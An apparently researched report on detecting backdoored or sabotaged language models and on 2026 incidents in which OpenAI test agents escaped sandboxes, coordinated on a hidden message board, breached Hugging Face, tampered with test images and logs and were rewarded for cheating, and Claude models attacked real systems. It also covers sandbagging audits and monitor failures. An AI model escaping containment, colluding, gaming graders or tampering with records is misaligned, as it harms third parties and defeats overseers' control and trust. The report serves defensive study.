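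Interpretability is the study of a model's internal signals. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks this list into components, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If a component related to graders' errors is active while the model writes a recipe, the auditor has a reason to investigate. This method requires access to the weights, or at least to the activations.

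The result is a good argument for giving auditors full access, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill. The experiment also used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it could not show how often the teams would have reported a flaw in a model that had none.

### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built an AI investigator and 56 models for it to examine, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach the models these behaviours and two to train them not to confess.

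The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It wrote 25,000 tokens while questioning each model and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They repeated each audit 16 times for every set of tools.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best extra tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a helper model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over the tools, success was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confession.

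Interpretability tools helped less than varied prompting. On the easiest models, they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than ordinary conversation. They were valuable in some cases, such as a model biased against AI regulation. The investigator found this bias in only 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary conversation, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed concepts related to AI governance. Two of the prompting tools still did better, with 15.

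Part of the problem was how the investigator used its tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered a basic text completion tool, the investigator never tried it. In other cases it had relevant evidence but formed the wrong hypothesis. A more capable investigator might do better, so these rates are a poor guide to what AI auditors can do now. The investigator also had no tool for searching training data, one of the methods that helped in Anthropic's audit.

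### When some of the suspects are clean

An investigator who doubts a model's records doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The UK AI Security Institute reproduced this uncertainty in an audit for "sandbagging", which is when a model performs below its real ability on a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages.

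After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, which is still worse than random guessing.

One promising remedy was to train the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored both to their full ability on that test. The same training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove tampering. A developer that only wants an accurate measurement can still train all its models this way before testing them, but an investigator trying to establish whether an employee sabotaged a model would need better evidence.

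Taylor and colleagues warn that their study had too few models, and only one team examining them, to estimate error rates reliably. The people who built the models were also trying to fool the auditors, which makes the test fairly realistic for sabotage by a skilled insider but perhaps too hard for a flaw that arises by accident.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Software can search for backdoors much faster than people can, but it cannot try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible triggers of five tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

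The US intelligence programme TrojAI studied two ways around this, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has other models for comparison, but the traces of a backdoor become too faint in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. This was arguably the programme's most successful method, though it takes much more computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation.

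A newer scanner from Microsoft narrows the search by exploiting the model's memory of its training data. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, it works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 continuations. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
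2. Find pieces of text that recur in these continuations.
3. Test each piece for signs of a trigger. The model may process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output may become unusually predictable.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

An approximate trigger is often enough. In one small model, a single token from the real trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

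Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, with a small change to the one that involved code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produced the fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. An earlier method, ICLScan, detected from none to two-thirds of the fixed-phrase models, depending on the model family, even though the researchers gave it the hidden behaviour to look for.

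The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still have a 5.5 per cent chance (0.8¹³) of passing all 13. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who has only an API cannot use it. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) says that the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response, may miss other kinds, and should be one part of a wider defence.

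The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, applied it to a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues use a different approach that requires no guess about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the ones on which the two models' activations differ most.

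The researchers tested eight backdoored models on 518 groups of prompts. They scored how well the method ranked the relevant groups in its top ten, with 1 being perfect. Its main measures scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. Prompts close to the trigger also stood out, so for a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the auditor could find the general subject without finding the exact trigger. But the method only ranks prompts, and a person still has to decide whether the top ones reveal a backdoor.

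Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to reconstruct. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert a chosen name, sentence or other content whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing a short poem. Their method runs the fine-tuned model and the original on 141 kinds of task and selects the three on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then looks for content that appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the original's.

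Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models from two families and reported few false alarms. Detection correlated closely with the strength of the attack, so a model that inserts the chosen content only occasionally could pass. The auditor must also include the poisoned task in the list of tasks to test. Access to the models' internal signals did not improve the search for that task.

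Comparing weights can work very well on small models, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that the false-alarm rate can depend on how the clean models were trained. The first version of its method flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones, but all the clean models in that test came from the same training recipe. The method then wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both errors, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in the test. Other detectors could easily have the same problem, since developers often change their training settings.

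### Detecting a backdoor as it acts

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes with an AUROC above 99 per cent on sleeper-agent models. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one.

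How well detection methods work depends on the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that several methods scored above 94 per cent on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. On a trigger that depended on context, two older methods did little better than chance, while the paper's own method was almost perfect.

These detectors are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing it beforehand. They react when the backdoor becomes active, but as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, an auditor rarely has a prompt that activates it. Monitoring can catch the first harmful answer if someone is ready to block it.

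A single attempt to find a trigger from a model's answers alone seldom succeeds. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's output back to it as the next prompt, which found a trigger in 2.16 per cent of attempts. Repeating the same prompt found one in 0.83 per cent. At the higher rate, 200 independent attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one trigger. But the rate varied from 7 per cent on one model to zero on another, so more attempts may not help on some models.

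The following results show how much error rates depend on the task. They are not a ranking, because some rates are per model and others are per attempt.

| Audit | Hidden flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed phrase | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, after correction | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
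| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | 2.16% of attempts | 2 of 1,185 attempts on clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58% of audits | Not measured, as every model had a flaw |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training the models | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 normal models |

### A public search in much larger models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three large models and a smaller warm-up model. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, nearly 50 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. Participants could send prompts and read activations through an API.

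In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the participant tushard reports from the firm's closing update that about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models. The number of people who tried is unclear, so these figures do not give a success rate.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant spent about a month on prompts and activations without solving any of the large models. On the last day, the participant compared the first model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. Only one part of the network had changed, and the tokens most affected included many with the letter O and full stops. With help from Google's Gemini model, the participant connected these with the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. When a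 user typed in a grid of Os and full stops, the backdoored model calculated the grid's next state. Comparing weights did not solve the other two models.

Two of the three backdoors escaped detection even though a public original was available for comparison. A company investigating its own frontier model would often be worse off, because no clean version may exist. It could compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, unless the data had been poisoned from the start.

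The contest also produced convincing false leads. tushard found that one model wrote a less secure password check when its system prompt gave the year as 2025, but not when it gave 2026. This closely resembled the insecure-code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. But a greeting in the system prompt had the same effect, and the real trigger had nothing to do with dates. Repeating a test and changing one detail at a time can expose many such coincidences, but even a reproducible unusual response doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

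### Planted flaws and real ones

In nearly all these experiments, researchers planted the flaw by fine-tuning, which may make it easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal signals, whereas a flaw that develops over long training may be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours would also help find naturally occurring ones.

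A flaw planted by researchers is a reasonable stand-in for sabotage, since a saboteur plants one too. But the method of planting matters, so the published detection rates are most relevant to an insider who alters a fine-tuning set and much less relevant to poison scattered through pretraining data. A skilled saboteur may also work harder to hide a flaw than a researcher testing a new detector.

Models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because most of its training pictures show them together. An outsider could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted backdoor. Detecting one reveals a safety problem but doesn't prove sabotage.

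False alarms are also a serious problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose a website scans 100,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors, with a scanner that catches 88 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. It would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Someone would then have to examine more than a thousand flagged models by hand or with a slower method.

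The same scanner would be more useful to a developer that already suspects a particular model. If investigators thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a backdoor, a clean scan would reduce that to about 1.3 per cent. But this calculation applies only to the kinds of backdoor on which researchers measured the 88 per cent detection rate. If the scanner cannot detect the kind an insider used, the chance after a clean scan is still about 10 per cent.

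## OpenAI's 2026 evaluation incident

A model may be able to interfere with the system that tests it, and the test result depends on that system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face and took over part of the infrastructure that was testing them. Nobody told them to do this. They started with access that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

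Most of the public evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the week of the attack. The three researchers, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment from it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they mention. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the remedies, so the evidence on those points comes only from OpenAI.

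### How OpenAI set up the tests

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a public set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

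The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to work persistently and collaborate with other agents. The research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes connect to a package service inside its network. The service could fetch packages from the internet and keep copies. Many other research workloads used the same service with the same credential.

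This arrangement was reasonable because a single gateway is easier to control than thousands of separate internet connections, and installations can still work when an outside site is down.

### From a request for a file to an intrusion

The incident began in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board. They did not have to break into anything, because they used the credential OpenAI had given them. On 26 May agents reached the internet through the service, and a month later agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator powers over the service.

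By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It had a rebuilt service running the next day and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service and started a new message board.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used this board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the web, and shared them with the rest. Between 11 and 13 July about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran programs on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some other data.

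Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew whose model was responsible, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of machines that supported the sandboxes, and one agent took over the connections to a live test machine that other agents were using. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

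In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them were looking for information about the grader. Many had already obtained the right flag by cheating, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had found the flag. The information the agents attacked Hugging Face to get therefore could not have raised their scores.

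### Where trust failed

OpenAI separated the agents from one another but let them all write to the same service, which kept what they left behind after a run ended. A discovery by one agent could therefore help every other agent, including agents in later runs. On 19 July, agents powered by a different internal model used material from the earlier attack to regain administrator access.

The shared credential made this worse because nobody could tell from it which run had left a particular file, or revoke it for one run without cutting off the others. OpenAI was right to remove it in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found a way to leave messages without it.

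The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, which gave false reassurance. They could reach the package service, which could reach the internet, so any agent that could make the service fetch an address of its choice was effectively online. A security team that lists only what a sandbox can connect to will miss such a route. It also has to check what each of those systems can connect to, and follow every path to its end.

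Hugging Face accepted credentials that its users had accidentally published, so the agents at first looked like ordinary account holders to its systems.

The agents also trusted one another too readily. One stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 active during the main attack quickly joined in.

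Finally, OpenAI had several warnings and did not connect them.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
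| 5 July | An administrator-level takeover of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Some of these signs had an innocent explanation. For example, agents might well scan a network as part of a hacking test. Together, though, the signs showed that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, could reach the internet and had seized a shared service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response.

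OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. It had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but it had not established why its agents were attacking the service or what else they had learned. Google made a similar mistake when it accepted Linwei Ding's explanation for one upload and did not search for earlier ones.

### A test image under a trusted name

The agents also tampered with the test materials. Starting on 9 July, one of them replaced the package service's copy of a trusted test image with an image it controlled, keeping the trusted name. If OpenAI's system had then started a target machine from that image, the agent would have controlled the target from the outset and could have passed without the skill the task was meant to measure.

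OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any workload downloaded or ran the image. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to make the service deliver altered targets, but never saw them succeed. This is fairly good evidence that the image did not affect any scores. It is weaker because the agents held administrator powers over the package service for part of that month, and an administrator can often change a system's records.

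If the altered image had run, it could have affected more than one test result, because any later test that requested the image by name might also have received the altered version. A model tested in August could have faced an easier task than one tested in June, and managers would have mistaken the difference for progress. A harness can prevent this by requesting each image by its hash and keeping test materials where the model under test cannot reach them.

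The takeover of the live test machine on 19 July raises the same problem, because other agents' results could have depended on software that an agent controlled. Agents also tried to interfere with scoring and the records of their runs. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the records they checked, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

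### Cheating that earned a reward

A false score in an evaluation misleads the people who read it, and in reinforcement learning it also trains the model to repeat whatever earned the score.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found cases where agents had been rewarded for breaking the rules. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In another task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent gave itself extra powers over its environment, changed the time and earned the reward.

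OpenAI then measured how often such behaviour occurred during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task, and serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The pattern fits what the agents did in July, but it cannot establish the cause. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed". To test this, it could train a model without the faulty tasks and compare it with the original, though this would be expensive for a large model. METR wants investigators to run experiments of this kind, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

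The effect resembles data poisoning, but it can happen without anyone intending it. When a task is faulty, the model can learn something its developer did not want, even though the training record correctly describes an approved run. A malicious insider could also break a task deliberately and have it pass for an accident, because OpenAI says the size of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that the model can solve every task in the intended way.

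After such training, a test score reflects both a model's ability to solve the tasks and its tendency to look for ways around them. The score may overstate that ability because the model cheated. It may also understate it, since some agents in July risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group.

Communication between agents also undermines the usual statistics. If a model passes half of 898 independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is

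1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 898) ≈ 0.033,

or about 3.3 percentage points. That calculation is worthless if one agent can find an answer, or a way to cheat, and pass it to hundreds of others.

### The 198 tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent). The test's creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

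Cheating on unsolved tasks can greatly inflate a model's score. A model that honestly solved 350 of the 898 tasks would score 39 per cent. If it also obtained the flags for all 198 unsolved tasks by cheating, its score would rise to 61 per cent. OpenAI's grader would have accepted those flags because it did not check how the model had found them. Managers might then mistake the result for a breakthrough, since no earlier model had solved any of these tasks.

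The same tasks could also help detect cheating. If a model solves a task that every earlier model failed, someone should read the record of that run before counting the answer. A correct answer would not prove that the model had cheated, since the task may only have been very hard.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began disconnecting its research sandboxes from the internet. It later removed the package service from that environment. By 23 July it had shut down the research model and closely related models, and had locked away their weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

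The longer-term measures address most of the failures of trust. OpenAI no longer allows high-risk workloads to reach the internet, even indirectly. Each must run in a virtual machine behind two independent layers of network control, so that if one layer fails, the other still blocks outside access. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess both whether and how a model completed a task, and that reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

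On 27 June, the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should instead pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also deciding in advance who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

Many of these alerts will come from software that reads the models' written reasoning. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate probably benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors while studying this incident. The monitors might do less well on unfamiliar behaviour.

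OpenAI also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the standing instructions and software from its public products. This result is encouraging but preliminary. Before using these instructions in hacking tests, OpenAI would need to check that they do not also reduce the hacking ability the tests are meant to measure.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

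OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests.

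In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The third, an internal model, broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

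OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier, while Anthropic's models encountered none because Anthropic had trusted a partner's network settings without adequately checking them. Instructions in a prompt cannot disconnect a machine from the network. Detection was also slow. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, some of which dated from April.

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. It revised that view in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious. It had also rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the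 evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted such evidence and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

That finding is also relevant to OpenAI's new monitoring. When Anthropic tested a similar monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

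Anthropic believes better network isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation would not help when a test requires internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### The European Commission's inquiries

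In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

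The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act would leave a serious gap, because developers often run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards at this stage.

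### Whether an AI agent is an insider

A month before the attack, Apollo Research argued that governments should treat misaligned AI models as an insider risk. AI models already have authorised access to classified networks and other sensitive systems, and insider risk includes unintended harm. Apollo Research concluded that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose, and that insider-risk programmes should cover both.

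The OpenAI incident supports much of this. Apollo Research had relied mainly on laboratory tests, whereas in this incident agents with legitimate access to a package service did real damage. However, the agents were insiders only at OpenAI and were intruders at Hugging Face. They also ran without the usual safeguards on tasks that told them to hack something, so the incident is weak evidence about how often an agent doing ordinary office work would behave this way.

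Access limits used for employees also work well for agents, because they restrict what an account can do regardless of who or what is using it. If each run had held its own credential, with permission only to download approved packages, the first message board would have been much harder to create. But the limits have to be tighter for agents, because a carelessly granted permission that one employee might never notice is much more likely to be found when thousands of agents are looking for a way to finish their tasks. "Functionally indistinguishable" therefore goes too far if it means that the same controls will work.

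Vetting is less reliable. Employers check a person's history on the assumption that past conduct predicts future conduct. Developers can also put the same model through a situation thousands of times, but Anthropic's audits before release still gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When Anthropic reran the incident in which its internal model had stopped, the model continued its attack in most of the reruns. Vetting can therefore only estimate how often a model misbehaves, and a low rate may not be low enough. If a model does something seriously harmful in one run out of 10,000, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that it will do so in 1,000 test runs, but an 86 per cent chance of at least one case when a developer launches 20,000 agents. Further training can also change the model and make the results out of date.

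The penalties that deter people may not deter AI agents at all. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's commentary, lists fines, imprisonment and the loss of a licence among the penalties that discourage people from wrongdoing. An agent has no money, liberty or career to lose. The nearest equivalent is a low score, and OpenAI's agents did respond to that. They expected the grader to disqualify them for cheating, but instead of stopping, they looked for a way to satisfy it. Penalties can still deter the people and companies that deploy agents, which is one argument for holding deployers liable.

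Developers will need help from specialists in human insiders to work out which of their methods apply to AI. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues for bringing the fields of personnel security and AI together. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* observes that security practitioners mostly don't think about AI, while AI experts mostly don't think about insiders. A similar division existed within OpenAI. One team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not understand its importance until after the attack.

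## Which software-security controls carry over and which need changing

Most of the failures in the public cases would be familiar to a security engineer who had never worked on AI. LiteLLM left an exposed key active, OpenAI let many workloads share one credential, and Google did not search Linwei Ding's history when it first caught him uploading files. Ordinary controls address all three, but they are much weaker against someone who tampers with a model through its training data, because the harm is encoded in the weights, where nobody can read it.

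The US standards agency NIST treats AI security as largely ordinary security. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, its general catalogue of controls lets organisations manage AI risk with "methods similar to those required for any type of software". *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's existing secure software framework to AI developers. Of the 48 tasks in the extended version, 42 come from the existing framework, and ten of those have no AI-specific additions. The six new tasks mostly concern protecting and checking training data and weights.

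This count does not show how hard each task is. Booth and colleagues warn that AI blurs the boundary between code and data. Developers can track and reproduce source code well, but they can only partly track how a set of weights was produced. Banerjee and Aarne go further and argue that model integrity needs its own security framework, but they could not find an existing one.

The public cases seem to favour NIST's view, but they leave out undetected attacks, and a backdoor that worked as intended might never be detected. The cases are therefore good evidence that ordinary controls would prevent many thefts and intrusions, but weak evidence of how much tampering those controls would miss.

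| Control | Cases it bears on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | LiteLLM's second compromise, OpenAI's shared credential | Carries over |
| Strong authentication | LiteLLM's stolen tokens, credentials exposed by Hugging Face users | Carries over |
| Network separation | OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests | Carries over |
| Patching | OpenAI's package service, LiteLLM's first compromise | Carries over for software, but not for weights |
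| Independent logs | Ding, OpenAI's agents | Carries over |
| Prompt removal of access | LiteLLM's exposed key, Mercor, Ding | Carries over |
| Two-party authorisation | Grok's system prompt, LiteLLM's second compromise | Carries over if software enforces it |
| Backups and limits on deletion | The Beijing engineer | Carries over |
| Fixed versions, hashes and signatures | PyTorch's test builds, LiteLLM | Carries over, but does not reveal poisoned weights |
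| Code review | The 250-document experiment, fine-tuning on insecure code | Needs adapting |
| Reproducible builds | The ByteDance allegation | Needs adapting |
| Data-loss alarms | Ding, the LLaMA and Mistral leaks | Needs adapting |
| Staff vetting | OpenAI's agents | Needs adapting for AI agents |
| Scanning for malicious code | Blind audits of models | No ready equivalent for backdoors |
| Hiding weights from whoever runs the machine | The Mistral leak | No ready equivalent, though confidential computing is promising |
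| Proof of what a model was trained on | The 250-document experiment | No ready equivalent at frontier scale |

### Familiar controls and why they were weak

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. LiteLLM's coding agents needed only to submit changes for review, but their platform had all of the account owner's permissions. In a draft outline, NIST (2026) extends the principle to AI agents and training pipelines. It suggests giving each pipeline its own identity, with access only to specific data sets, model files and computers. At OpenAI, separate identities would have let staff cut off one test run without stopping the other workloads that used the package service.

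Software can issue a credential for each run automatically, so this measure should take little of researchers' time once someone has built it. Narrow permissions take more, because a researcher investigating why a model fails may not know in advance which checkpoints or data sets will matter, and has to stop and ask for access each time.

Strong authentication carries over too, but it only establishes who is logging in. Google required two-factor authentication, but this didn't stop Ding, who was using his own account. Programs usually identify themselves with tokens, and anyone who steals a token can use it. LiteLLM's attacker satisfied a two-engineer rule by using two stolen identities. Tokens that expire quickly would give a thief less time to use them.

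OpenAI and Anthropic both intended their hacking tests to run offline. Network separation would have worked if OpenAI had traced every indirect route to the internet and Anthropic had checked its partner's settings. Separation hinders research because agents often need to install software. A developer can supply a fixed collection of approved packages, but someone has to maintain it, and researchers have to wait when a package is missing.

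Patching is more complicated because fixes can be incomplete and updates can themselves be compromised. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about in its package service, but its agents reached the internet again the day after testing resumed. In March, LiteLLM's release system automatically installed a compromised update to a security scanner. PyPI's recommended cooldown, which delays installing new releases except for urgent fixes, is a reasonable compromise.

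Nobody can patch a poisoned model this way, so Booth and colleagues recommend planning for the time and expense of rebuilding a model, and deciding in advance when to stop using one or return to an earlier version.

Logs need to be stored where the people and agents they describe cannot alter them. OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the records of their own runs. Someone also needs to examine the logs. Google already had traces of Ding's early uploads, and OpenAI had several alerts that no one connected.

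Removing access promptly is among the cheapest controls. LiteLLM had months to cancel its exposed key, and Google left Ding's access in place for three weeks after detecting his December upload.

Pressure to work quickly explains some of these failures. LiteLLM had just relaxed its approval rule to publish releases more often, and OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue. At $2 per GPU-hour, pausing 8,000 GPUs for half an hour costs $8,000, while leaving them idle for a month costs about $11.5 million. Skipping the short pause did not save OpenAI time in the end, because its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold a month after the attack.

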